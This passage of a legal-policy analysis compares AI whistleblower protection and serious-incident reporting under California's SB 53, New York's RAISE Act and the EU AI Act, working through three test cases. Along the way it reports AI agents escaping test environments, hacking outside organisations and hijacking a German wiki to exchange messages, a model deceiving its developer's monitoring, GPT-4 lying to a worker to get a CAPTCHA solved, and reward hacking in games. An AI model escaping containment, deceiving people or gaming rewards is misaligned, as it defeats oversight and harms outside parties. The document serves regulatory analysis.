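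The AI Act will eventually help, because it treats recruitment as a high-risk use and requires developers to examine training data for bias. But these duties do not apply until 2 December 2027, and they will cover a system already in use before that date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The Digital Omnibus also allows companies to process sensitive data to look for bias in other systems, but states that this creates no obligation to look.

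The engineer may also be able to report a breach of data-protection law. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the annex does list, requires companies to process personal data fairly and restricts solely automated decisions that significantly affect someone. If the developer lets the model reject applicants without human involvement or proper safeguards, the engineer can report a suspected breach of the GDPR. The argument for a breach is weaker if a recruiter makes each decision and uses the score as only one factor.

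The EU's equal-treatment laws also ban retaliation. In *Hakelbracht* (2019), a Belgian shop manager said she had lost her job after objecting to her employer's refusal to hire a pregnant applicant. The EU Court of Justice held that national law could not limit protection to formal witnesses and had to cover employees who supported the applicant informally. The case concerned sex discrimination, but the EU's race-equality directive has similar wording. An engineer who defends rejected applicants could rely on that directive, though it lacks the Whistleblower Directive's reporting channels and protection for going public.

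National law may fill the remaining gap. In Ireland, the engineer can report the discrimination as a failure to comply with a legal obligation. In Germany, unlawful discrimination in hiring normally leads to compensation, not a criminal penalty or a fine, so the whistleblower act generally does not cover it. If a justified job requirement explains the difference between ethnic groups and the company has complied with the GDPR, there is no breach to report in either country.

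**The deleted chats.** In the unlawful version, the company keeps chats that users have formally asked it to erase. This breaches the GDPR, and the Directive clearly protects the engineer. In the lawful version, the engineer could argue that a "delete" button defeats the purpose of the right to erasure if it only clears the user's own history. An obscure explanation in the terms might also mislead consumers, which would breach a consumer law listed in the Directive. If the explanation is clear and nobody can be identified from the data, the company has the better argument.

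The tester who finds that a chatbot encourages suicidal users to harm themselves cannot rely on California's SB 243, because it is not EU law, and in both versions would have to rely on broader European duties. EU product-safety law requires businesses to sell only safe consumer products, so a dangerous product can be unlawful even if no specific rule governs its design. But whether an app counts as a product when it is not part of a physical one is disputed, as it is in the United States. A listed directive on digital services also requires those services to have the qualities that consumers can reasonably expect, which would include a chatbot not encouraging suicide.

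The AI Act prohibits some systems that manipulate people or exploit vulnerabilities such as age or disability in a way that is likely to cause significant harm. A chatbot that gradually starts to agree with a suicidal user may not fall under this prohibition. The tester would have a stronger case with evidence that the developer designed the chatbot to keep distressed users talking. The tester could send this evidence to the AI Office, which under the Digital Omnibus supervises most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model.

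These duties are broad enough to give the tester reasonable grounds to suspect a breach in many situations where the same harmful conduct would be lawful in California. However, they do not amount to a public-danger standard. The Directive does not protect a tester who knows that the company has met all its duties and warns that people may still die, though Irish law could.

### Employees in the United States

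The AI Act covers companies that put general-purpose models on the EU market wherever they are based, as the text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. A US developer can therefore breach the act, and AIWI confirms that people outside the EU may use the AI Office's tool to report breaches.

But the Directive does not protect the engineer against retaliation. Koivula and Koch explain that it covers people only if EU law governs their working relationship, regardless of citizenship. A person who works in the United States under an EU employment contract can qualify, as can someone who works in the EU under an American contract. An ordinary employee of a US laboratory who lives in California and has a Californian contract does not qualify.

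American law may not fill this gap. Section 1102.5 does not cover violations of EU law, and SB 53 does not list the AI Office among the recipients of protected reports. AIWI suggests that some employees could gain protection through the US Securities and Exchange Commission if the company has misled its shareholders, but they would have to follow a separate procedure. If the facts also reveal a breach of Californian or federal law, the engineer should report them to an American agency before contacting the AI Office or at the same time. A colleague in the company's Dublin office could send the AI Office the same evidence and rely on Irish law if the company retaliated.

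## Serious incidents under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires some companies to report a "serious incident", which can be a single death or a breach of the EU rules that protect fundamental rights. Bias and privacy failures can therefore be reportable in the EU, although neither is a critical safety incident under SB 53 or the RAISE Act. The duty falls on providers, which are broadly the companies that develop a system or model and supply it under their own name. Article 73 covers providers of high-risk AI systems and probably has no practical effect until December 2027. Article 55 covers providers of the most powerful general-purpose models and has applied since August 2025.

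### What counts as a serious incident

Under Article 3(49) of the act, which the European Commission (2025) quotes in draft guidance, an event or fault involving an AI system is a serious incident if it causes one of these outcomes, directly or indirectly:

- the death of a person, or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of obligations under EU law that are intended to protect fundamental rights;
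- serious harm to property or the environment.

Indirect harm matters because AI systems often affect people through someone else's decision. If a hospital's AI system misses a tumour and the doctor relies on its result, the patient's death can be a serious incident even though a human made the diagnosis.

A death can count as a serious incident even if the company has broken no law. Bias and privacy failures usually count only if they breach an EU obligation, so a harmful but lawful practice that injures nobody will rarely be reportable. The act does not explain when harm to health or property is "serious". DLA Piper (2025) notes that industry has widely criticised the definition's vague terms.

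| Harm | Serious incident in the EU | Critical safety incident in California and New York |
|---|---|---|
| Death | One death | One death, if it results from a loss of control or from theft of or tampering with model weights |
| Injury | Serious harm to one person's health | Any bodily injury with the same causes |
| Critical infrastructure | Serious and irreversible disruption | No separate category |
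| Fundamental rights | A breach of EU obligations that protect them | Not covered |
| Property | Serious harm, with no fixed sum | More than $1 billion, from a catastrophic risk |
| Environment | Serious harm | No separate category |
| A model deceiving its developer | No separate category | Covered without any harm, if it shows a materially increased catastrophic risk |

The EU definition is broader in most respects but not all. If a model tricks its developer's monitoring system and harms nobody, the incident may be reportable in California, while the EU definition requires one of the four outcomes. The word "irreversible" could also exclude serious events. If an AI agent shut down a power grid and engineers restored it the next day, the company could argue that it did not have to report the incident unless someone was hurt or property was badly damaged.

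### High-risk systems

An AI system is high-risk if it is a certain kind of regulated product, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one. It is also high-risk if its use is on a list that includes recruitment and credit scoring, with some exceptions for systems that perform only minor tasks.

Under *Article 73*, as published by the European Commission, the provider must report a serious incident to the market surveillance authority (the national product regulator) in the country where it happened. The provider must report as soon as it establishes that its system caused the incident, or is reasonably likely to have caused it, and normally no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death, and two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", which broadly means a breach that harms people in several member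 states. A provider without all the facts can send an incomplete report and finish it later.

The provider must then investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could hide the cause. SB 53 and the RAISE Act require only a short statement of what happened.

Some providers already have to report incidents under other EU laws, such as those on medical devices. Article 73 requires these providers to report only breaches of fundamental rights. For a maker of AI medical devices, the act adds a duty to report discrimination, since the medical-device rules already cover deaths and injuries. The authority that receives such a report must inform the public bodies that protect fundamental rights, which can include equality and data-protection bodies.

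Under Article 26, a company that uses a high-risk system, called a "deployer", must also report any serious incident it identifies, immediately telling the provider and then the authority. For example, an employer that identified a serious incident involving a biased hiring tool it had bought would have to tell the authority as well as the seller.

### Whether the Digital Omnibus delays Article 73

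The Digital Omnibus postponed the main duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. It is less clear whether it also delayed Article 73, which is in a different chapter of the act. The *Article 73* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives a starting date of 2 August 2026, and the Commission's consolidated text shows no change to the article's wording.

However, the postponed provisions appear to include the rules that classify a system as high-risk. If so, Article 73 is formally in force but covers no systems until those rules start, because a duty on providers of high-risk systems depends on a rule in force that defines those systems. Companies have a better argument on this point than a regulator, who could answer that the list of high-risk uses is already public and that Article 73 has its own starting date.

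Article 73 required the European Commission to publish guidance by 2 August 2025. The Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) announced only a draft, on 26 September. The law firm Latham & Watkins expected the final version to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Commission is not known to have issued it by early December. The draft does not cover general-purpose models with systemic risk, so it gives their developers little direct help.

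### General-purpose models with systemic risk

Article 55 applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The act presumes that a model poses such risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in SB 53. The company's revenue does not matter.

act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* quotes the duty. A provider must "keep track of, document and report" relevant information about serious incidents, along with possible corrective measures, to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. It must do so "without undue delay". The Commission published a reporting template in November 2025 and made clear that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

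Article 55 sets no number of days. The deadlines are in the safety and security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code published in July 2025 that companies can use to show that they comply with the act. Signatories agree to send a first report within

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of model weights;
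- 10 days for a death;
- 15 days for serious harm to physical or mental health, property or the environment, or a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights.

These periods start on the day the company learns that its model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough. The first report describes the harm, the model and what the company has done so far. Until the incident is resolved, the company must send an update at least every four weeks. It must send a final report, with an analysis of the cause, within 60 days after the incident is resolved.

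The code also asks companies to look beyond their own monitoring systems for incidents, for example in news stories and research papers, and to make it easier for users and other businesses to report them.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among the companies on the Commission's first list of signatories in August 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains the reporting deadlines. Meta declined to sign. Article 55 still binds companies that do not sign, but they have to show compliance in another way. They also have more room to argue about timing, because the article only requires them to report serious incidents "without undue delay".

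Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026, criticises the EU for requiring neither an independent investigation after an incident nor routine sharing of the lessons with other developers. The European Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model, under procedures set out in one of its regulations, but it does not have to do so after each incident.

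### The Commission's response to the 2026 incidents

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face hack to the AI Office, although California's officials had concluded that SB 53 did not require a report there.

Commentators still disagree about whether OpenAI had to report the hack in the EU. Fischer and Presta (2026) write in *AI Goes Off Script*, an article for a US think tank, that the hack arguably was not a serious incident as the Act defines it, because it caused no death, injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, breach of fundamental rights or serious harm to property. They add that the Commission's non-binding guidance counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the hack was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

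OpenAI filed no formal report after its agents targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, published on 18 September 2026. Independent researchers said that the agents had tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI said that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the researchers' claim. Euractiv suggests that the company may be interpreting "serious incident" narrowly.

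News accounts conflict on whether OpenAI reported the incident in which its agents took over a German website and used it to exchange messages. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, citing Reuters, states that the Commission confirmed receiving a report. Euractiv states that OpenAI did not report the incident. Both refer to a Commission warning that incident reports are not a "tick-box" exercise, so one of them may have misunderstood which incident the Commission meant.

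The Next Web also points out that a model's unintended behaviour has no obvious reporting deadline if nobody can show harm. Outside researchers discovered the takeover of the German site, which no monitoring system had caught, and a duty to report cannot help if the company never notices the incident.

The Commission responded in several steps:

- On 31 July, two days before its enforcement powers began, senior officials said that developers should have tools to monitor their systems for security risks, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *EU Says Necessary to Monitor High Risk AI Systems* (2026).
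- By late August, the AI Office had sent its first formal requests for information to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and more than 30 other providers, according to Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese analysis.
- On 9 October, the European Commission held a special meeting of its scientific panel on incidents in which developers had lost control of models.
- On 14 October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations.

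Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, adds that both companies had already provided documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered them insufficient. The office's requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. One question was whether companies run their models in environments the models cannot escape.

On 4 December, Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, writes that these could begin in December or slip to January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. The Commission had not announced any formal investigations by 6 December.

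### The argument that research is exempt

The companies' main defence may be Article 2(8), which exempts research and testing before release. The act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research before their release.

Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the hack probably falls outside the reporting duty. OpenAI was running an internal test, and it has said that the model mainly responsible was a research model it never released. Küsters calls this gap structural because companies run their most demanding tests before releasing a model. He compares AI unfavourably with aviation, where independent accident investigators also examine test flights.

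The European Digital SME Alliance, which represents smaller technology firms, points out that GPT-5.6 Sol, another model involved in the hack, is a released product available in Europe. If it was already on the market at the time of the hack, OpenAI would find it harder to argue that Article 55 did not apply to it.

The Commission could also rely on a different part of Article 55, which requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's "development" as well as from its release and use. That word would mean little if everything before release were exempt. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research, which suggests that the Commission may take this approach. The companies could answer that the duty begins only once a model is on the market, and then covers how they developed it.

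Article 2(8) does not exempt testing in real-world conditions, which the act defines as a trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory to gather reliable data. The agents reached real companies' systems, but an accidental escape does not fit that definition well.

OpenAI is probably most exposed over its risk assessment, because the duty to assess risk refers to development and the company did report the hack. The exemption is a stronger defence against a claim that OpenAI should have reported an incident involving only unreleased models.

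### The three test cases under Articles 73 and 55

**The hiring model.** In the unlawful version, the discrimination could be a serious incident even though nobody is physically hurt, because recruitment is a high-risk use and racial discrimination against applicants breaches duties that protect a fundamental right. The provider would normally have 15 days to report it, or two days if the tool was sold across the EU and had discriminated against applicants in several countries.

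The duty is unlikely to have any effect before 2 December 2027, and even then it may not cover a tool that was already in use. Article 73 also refers to systems "placed on the Union market", and the developer in this case could argue that it has never put the model on the market because it uses the model to choose its own staff. It would still be a deployer, and deployers must tell the authority about serious incidents.

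In the lawful version, a justified job requirement explains the gap between ethnic groups. The company has breached no duty, so it has nothing to report.

The same bias may not be reportable in a general chatbot. For example, a chatbot might give less ambitious career advice to people with names common in one ethnic group. Giving general advice is not a listed high-risk use, so Article 73 does not apply. Article 55 could apply if the chatbot runs on a model with systemic risk, but someone would have to show that the advice breached an EU obligation. EU law bans racial discrimination in services offered to the public, though it is uncertain how a court would apply that ban to differences in a chatbot's answers.

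If an employer starts using the chatbot to rank applicants, Article 25 treats that employer as the provider of a high-risk system, because the employer has given a general-purpose system a high-risk purpose. The employer would then have to report the discrimination, although the developer may understand the fault better.

Keeping chats that users have asked the company to erase breaches the GDPR, which protects a fundamental right. But a serious incident must be an incident or malfunction of an AI system, and here people at the company decided to keep the data, so the AI Act probably does not require a report in either version. If a model with systemic risk instead repeated one user's deleted chat to another user, that would look like a malfunction that led to a breach of data-protection duties, and a signatory to the code would have 15 days to report it.

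Article 33 of the GDPR separately requires a company to notify the data-protection authority of a personal data breach within 72 hours of learning about it, where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights at risk. If the risk is high, the company must also tell the people affected. A personal data breach is a breach of security that leads, for example, to the loss of personal data or unauthorised access to it. The company would therefore have to notify the authority if hackers stole the chats, but not if it only kept them too long. According to Agent Liability EU, a compliance website, this duty applies in parallel with reporting under the AI Act, so one event could require both reports.

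**The chatbot and suicidal users.** The EU rules differ most from SB 53 in this case, because a single suicide can be a serious incident even if the company has broken no law. A general chatbot is not normally a high-risk system, so the duty to report would come from Article 55, and would apply only if the chatbot runs on a model with systemic risk. A signatory to the code would have 10 days to report a death and 15 to report serious harm from an attempted suicide.

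The code requires a report once the company reasonably suspects a link between its chatbot and the death, even an indirect one. The company could dispute that the chatbot caused the death, since people who die by suicide often have several reasons for their distress. But it would be hard to dismiss a conversation, shortly before the death, in which the chatbot agreed with the user's wish to die.

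If a tester finds a fault in a chatbot before anyone is hurt, the company does not yet have to report it under Article 55, because a failure in a test is not a serious incident, however often the tester can repeat it. The company may still have to reduce the risk under the EU's product-safety or consumer laws. If a user later dies and the company conceals the chatbot's role, a tester who works in the EU can report a breach of the AI Act and rely on the Whistleblower Directive for protection.

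## Arguments for and against the catastrophic-risk limit

New York and the EU protect some warnings, and the EU requires some incident reports, whether or not more than 50 people could be hurt. People still disagree about whether California was right to set that threshold. Encode, which co-sponsored SB 53, defends the narrow protection as a compromise. Trade groups wanted to protect employees only for reporting violations of law. LawAI and several whistleblower organisations want the law to cover smaller dangers and more people.

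### Whether other laws already cover everyday harms

The bill's sponsors argued that AI needed a special rule in a letter that the Senate Judiciary Committee quoted in April 2025. In established industries, they wrote, a safety hazard probably violates some law, so existing law protects an employee who discloses it. They called AI "a nearly unregulated industry", where dangerous conduct might be legal. Defenders of the limit can add that everyday harms such as discrimination are usually illegal already, so employees need a special rule only for grave dangers that no law addresses.

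This is largely true of bias and privacy. Discrimination in hiring, lending and housing is illegal, and California has a broad privacy statute. Legislators have often considered the practices that remain lawful in these fields and chosen to allow them. Discrimination law, for example, permits job requirements that the employer can justify. An engineer who objects to such a requirement is disagreeing with the law, not reporting a danger that legislators overlooked.

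It is much less true of consumer safety. If a chatbot's suicide-prevention protocol meets every legal requirement but fails in very long conversations, legislators probably never considered that failure. The sponsors described the same situation on a larger scale. Their letter explains why employees should be able to report lawful dangers, but not why the danger must threaten more than 50 people.

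SB 53's limit also excludes risks from lawful federal activity, even grave ones. Luskin compares this with the atomic tests in Nevada, which were lawful but killed people and damaged the health of others.

The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups thought no special rule was necessary. In a letter that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted in September 2025, they objected to rewriting whistleblower law "for just one industry". They preferred a rule based on illegality because it draws a clear line, while researchers often disagree about what is risky.

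The letter overstates what existing law covers. It cites section 6310 of the Labor Code, which protects reports of unsafe working conditions, so it does not help an employee worried about customers. The letter also states that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects reports of substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety, but that act covers fraud and securities violations. In addition, an engineer who has seen only a hiring model's scores cannot always tell whether something illegal has happened.

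### Trade secrets and misuse

Sunny Gandhi of Encode told the San Francisco Public Press that if too many people had whistleblower protection, many more "might take advantage of this in an unfair way". He said Encode wanted to protect the public but also took the companies' concerns about trade secrets seriously. According to the Assembly committee's analysis of the July draft, the Chamber of Commerce and its allies had made a similar argument about it. They feared that even a rule limited to people who work on critical risks could cover anyone in trust and safety or model testing.

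SB 53 protects trade secrets mainly by restricting who can receive a report. An employee who sends a model's design to a newspaper or a competitor has no protection under the act, and lowering the threshold of 50 victims would not change that. Reports to the Attorney General are exempt from public-records requests, and the office must strongly consider the risk to trade secrets before passing them on. Officials could still leak a report, or hackers could steal it. But a report about a biased hiring model would usually contain less sensitive information than the reports SB 53 already allows about a model's ability to help make weapons.

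An employee who expects to lose their job might also make a weak report to gain protection. The company would then have to justify the dismissal by clear and convincing evidence, which is expensive even if it wins. But the employee can already try this under California's general statute by alleging that the company has broken a law. A lower threshold would extend the tactic only to complaints about lawful conduct, and the employee would still need reasonable cause to believe the danger existed.

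Experience in the EU gives some idea of how common misuse might be. The AI Whistleblower Initiative's *AI Whistleblower Recommendations in CA's Working Group Report* argues that wider protection there has not produced an overwhelming number of reports and that companies are very satisfied with their expanded reporting channels. It cites a 2021 publication by EQS, which sells whistleblowing software. EU member states had until December 2021 to implement the Whistleblower Directive, so evidence from that year cannot show much about its effects.

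Since 1999, the United Kingdom's Public Interest Disclosure Act has protected workers who report a breach of a legal obligation or a danger to any individual's health or safety. Public Concern at Work, a British whistleblowing charity, counted 157 claims under the act in 1999–2000 and 1,761 in 2008–09. Even the later figure is less than one claim a year for every 10,000 people in work. These figures count legal claims, not reports, and do not show how many workers acted in bad faith or revealed trade secrets.

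In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large US companies. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, where whistleblowers can often claim a share of the money the government recovers, and 14% in industries where they cannot. They found no evidence that these rewards led to more frivolous lawsuits. A reward is a stronger temptation to misuse the law than protection from dismissal, so this result counts against Gandhi's argument. But it may apply less to AI, because a false invoice is easier to check than a prediction about an AI model.

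More internal reports may also benefit the company. *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) found that US companies with more internal reports tended to face fewer major lawsuits and lower government fines. This is only a correlation, and well-managed companies may be better at both encouraging reports and avoiding lawsuits.

This evidence suggests that misuse would be manageable, and that restricting who can receive disclosures controls it more than the catastrophic-risk threshold does. However, none of the evidence comes from AI companies, whose secrets may be unusually valuable.

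### Who can best judge a danger

Defenders of the limit can also cite LawAI's point that covered employees' reports are likely to be better informed. Most officials lack the expertise to evaluate advanced models, so they have good reason to want reports from people who understand the evidence.

But a specialist in weapons risks is not the best judge of whether a model is biased, so if expertise is the reason for the limit, it is also a reason to protect experts on bias who report bias. Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led Google's Ethical AI team, and few people at the company knew more about bias in its models. Gebru left in 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the bias and environmental costs of large language models, and Google fired Mitchell after she protested. Google maintains that Gebru resigned and that Mitchell broke its rules on confidential documents. Someone with the same job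 today would be a covered employee under SB 53 only if they also worked on critical safety incidents.

Even when a risk is catastrophic, employees outside the safety team may see the evidence first. A customer support worker might read a conversation in which a model helps a user make a nerve agent, and could describe it accurately without being able to build or test a model. The law already requires reasonable cause, which a poorly informed report is unlikely to meet, so the rule about job duties mainly excludes people who have good evidence but whose jobs don't qualify.

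The rule also makes protection depend partly on how a company organises its staff. OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling future AI systems. If a company disbanded such a team today and moved its members to product work, they might no longer be covered employees, even though they would know as much about the risks as before.

### Whether a broader bill could have passed

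Supporters can argue that California could not have passed a broader law, and that the narrow one takes nothing away from anyone. Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, which also contained whistleblower protections, after intense pressure from industry. At the September 2025 hearing, whose transcript CalMatters published, Senator Wiener described SB 53 as "very light touch".

The votes suggest the Legislature would have accepted broader protection. The Senate floor analysis lists three committee votes on SB 53 with no votes against, and the full Senate passed an early version 37 to 0. The Assembly privacy committee approved the July version, which covered all employees and outside risk assessors, 10 to 0, and the narrower final version 12 to 1.

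The greater obstacle was probably the Governor. In the parts of his 2024 veto message that the Assembly committee quoted, Newsom criticised SB 1047 for focusing on the largest models and applying strict standards to even basic functions, but did not mention whistleblowers. In 2025 Wiener also dropped mandatory audits and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, so it is impossible to tell whether Newsom would have signed a bill with those concessions and broader whistleblower protection. The Chamber of Commerce and its allies still opposed the bill unless it was amended further, though Anthropic supported it.

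The argument that SB 53 takes nothing away is correct for statutory protections, because the law expressly preserves the general statute and gives employees more violations to report. Luskin finds it unclear whether SB 53 also preserves claims that courts have created, such as the claim for dismissal against public policy. She thinks that claim gives AI employees significant rights without SB 53's "near impossible burdens". If a court applied SB 53's limits to that claim, the law would make some employees worse off.

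Political compromise is also a weaker reason to keep the limit now than it was to accept it in 2025. In November 2025, Wiener told the San Francisco Public Press that he had no plans to update SB 53. Since then, the Hugging Face hack has led even OpenAI to ask for amendments, though its proposals do not concern whistleblowers.

### Predicting the number of victims

LawAI calls the threshold unprecedented and warns that uncertainty about the number of victims will deter employees from reporting. Luskin calls it "arbitrary and ambiguous" and asks whether it would cover human error or a weakness in a model's design.

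Industry groups also complained that the law was vague. The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade association, objected that the July definition of catastrophic risk left room for "subjective interpretation by whistleblowers or regulators". The Chamber of Commerce and its allies made a similar objection to the final wording. Like the critics, the trade groups expected disputes about what qualifies, but they feared too many reports rather than too few.

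The threshold is less demanding than some critics suggest, because an employee needs only "reasonable cause to believe" that there is a "foreseeable and material risk" of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The employee does not have to predict the number of victims, and the expected number can be below 50. Suppose a tester finds that a model gives usable instructions for making a toxin, and thinks an attack would have a 90% chance of hurting five people and a 10% chance of hurting 100. The expected number of victims is 14.5, but a 10% chance of hurting 100 people could still be a foreseeable and material risk. An employer could reply that 10% is too low to be material, and the statute does not settle the point.

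The threshold should therefore cause little difficulty for warnings about nerve agents or engineered viruses, which could plainly hurt hundreds of people. It creates uncertainty for failures of unknown scale, such as an autonomous cyberattack that might spread from one hospital to others. An employee warning about a robot that could fracture a person's skull knows that the warning does not qualify, because even a bad accident would normally hurt only a few people.

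Uncertainty deters people partly because the consequences of losing are so severe. Margaret Mitchell told a Senate hearing in 2024 that a whistleblower is "you and you alone" against a rich company and its lawyers. An employee who thinks a court would probably find their belief reasonable may still decide not to risk their career.

Luskin predicts that companies will use the law's qualifications to get claims dismissed. The early history of Sarbanes-Oxley supports her prediction. In *Unfulfilled Expectations* (2007), the law professor Richard Moberly reviewed more than 700 decisions from the act's first three years. Employees won only 3.6% of cases at the initial stage, a Department of Labor investigation. Moberly found that officials often rejected claims because the employee or the report fell outside the act's legal limits, though some of the claims were no doubt weak. SB 53 has more of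 these limits than Sarbanes-Oxley, including ones based on the employee's job, the kind of incident and the number of victims.

### Small failures as early warnings

Large failures often have the same causes as smaller ones that came before them. If employees can safely report only the large failures, officials may miss the chance to prevent them.

The Assembly committee's July analysis cited minor episodes in support of SB 53. In one, an AI system playing a boat-racing game learned to drive in circles and catch fire because this earned more points than winning. In another, GPT-4 told a worker that it had impaired vision so that the worker would solve a puzzle meant to block bots. AI models that were losing at chess sometimes hacked their opponent. Nobody was hurt in these cases, but the committee treated them as signs that developers might lose control of more capable systems. An employee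 who reported a similar episode under SB 53 would have to show reasonable cause to believe that it revealed a catastrophic danger or a violation of the act.

Events since then have strengthened the argument. *Trust but Verify* notes that risks that were hypothetical when SB 53 passed are now documented concerns, including models that found and exploited previously unknown software vulnerabilities. A Tech Policy Press article discusses a hypothetical OpenAI employee who realised before the Hugging Face hack that the model might escape its test environment, and warned the government. The article concludes that it is unclear whether the law would have protected this employee. Under SB 53, protection would depend on whether the employee could reasonably foresee a catastrophe as well as an escape.

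This argument applies to some small failures more than others. Officials would learn little from a biased hiring model about whether another model could help someone make a weapon. The bias may be a sign that managers ignore test results, which could matter for every kind of risk, but one case is weak evidence of that. Officials who received many reports of this kind might also overlook more urgent ones.

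The chatbot in the third test case is a much better example of an early warning. Its suicide safeguards fail in very long conversations, and its safeguards against giving weapons instructions might fail in the same way. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. If the tester found that the chatbot also gave usable instructions for a chemical weapon, SB 53 would protect a covered employee who reported this as a catastrophic danger. It would not protect a report about the suicide safeguards, even though their failure led the tester to discover the weapons problem.

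### What employees believe about their rights

When politicians present a law as whistleblower protection, employees may wrongly think it covers them. At the September 2025 hearing, Wiener summarised part of the protection as "anytime someone sees something, say something". He also said that people at AI labs who see something dangerous to public safety should be able to speak without fear of retribution. He did not mention in these remarks that the employee must have a particular job or that the danger must usually threaten more than 50 people. An engineer who relied on his remarks and reported a lawful but harmful product could lose their job and have no claim under SB 53.

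Underestimating the law's protection may be just as harmful as overestimating it. The San Francisco Public Press wrongly reported that the law protects most warnings only after harm has occurred, and an employee who believed this might stay silent about a danger they could safely report. The common claim that employees who report bias or privacy failures have no statutory protection could have the same effect.

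The AI Whistleblower Initiative surveyed current and former employees of frontier AI companies and reported that they were "consistently unaware" of their rights and of the internal channels they could use. One respondent felt uncomfortable even asking about the company's procedures. Very few current employees trusted the government to act quickly and knowledgeably on a report. The organisation gave no figures for these preliminary findings, and people who answer a whistleblower group's survey may not be typical. The findings also concern the law before SB 53, so they do not show that SB 53 has misled anyone.

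Better notices would solve much of this problem without changing who has protection. SB 53 requires developers to tell covered employees about their rights under the act, and California separately requires employers to display information about the general whistleblower law. A developer could combine the two in one notice to all staff, with examples of reports that each law does and does not protect. The AI Whistleblower Initiative suggests testing whether such information works. Companies could be required to show that 90% of a random sample of employees can correctly answer 80% of a set of non-trivial questions about their options.

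### SB 53 as a template

Critics also fear that other legislatures will copy the limit. According to the San Francisco Public Press, OpenAI and a political group funded by technology investors lobbied Governor Hochul to bring the RAISE Act into line with SB 53.

The limit on whistleblower protection has had less influence than critics feared. New York did not adopt SB 53's whistleblower section. Illinois did, but its general whistleblower law also protects reports of public danger. The main federal bill, S. 1792, does not require a minimum number of deaths. Copying SB 53's limit would do the most harm in a state whose general law protects only reports of legal violations, because employees there would be in the same position as Californians.

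The template argument is stronger for incident reporting because New York replaced its original, broader list of reportable incidents with California's. As a result, a company may not have to report an event like the Hugging Face hack to either state.

### Three ways to widen the protection

California could adopt a public-danger standard, protect contractors, or add harms such as discrimination and privacy violations to the dangers that employees can report. The general statute already protects all three employees in the test cases when the conduct they report is unlawful, so these changes would matter mainly when the conduct is lawful.

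| Change | Hiring model | Deleted chats | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public-danger standard | No | No | Yes, if the danger is substantial |
| Protection for contractors | No | No | No |
| List of added harms | Only if it includes gaps the employer can justify | Only if it includes uses of data that users have agreed to | Yes, if it includes self-harm |

The simplest way to adopt a public-danger standard would be to delete the words "resulting from a catastrophic risk" from SB 53's whistleblower section. The tester could then report the chatbot, but only if they were a covered employee of a frontier developer. Adding the standard to California's general whistleblower statute instead would protect every employee in the state.

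Trade groups would probably object that "substantial" and "specific" are subjective. But SB 53 already uses both words, and courts have applied similar language in federal and New York law for decades. The change would remove the need to estimate the number of victims. As in New York, it would not help the engineers in the lawful hiring and privacy cases.

Extending whistleblower protection to contractors could matter a great deal, since contractors often outnumber employees in the AI industry, according to the San Francisco Public Press. It would not help any of the three people in the test cases, who are all employees. If the state added contractors to SB 53, a freelance tester who reported a catastrophic danger would be protected. To protect a tester who reported unlawful discrimination, the state would have to add contractors to the general statute.

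Some of these workers may already have protection. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) points to California's broad definition of an employee and its rules on joint employers. The law firm advises AI developers to consider ensuring that their contractors and service providers also comply. But a genuinely independent worker would still have no claim under either whistleblower statute.

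In July 2025, the Chamber of Commerce and its allies objected to calling contractors "employees", because this could cause disputes about their status under other laws. They suggested the term "covered person" for both employees and contractors. Wiener could therefore have met this objection without removing contractors from the bill, although the trade groups also worried about how many people the bill would cover.

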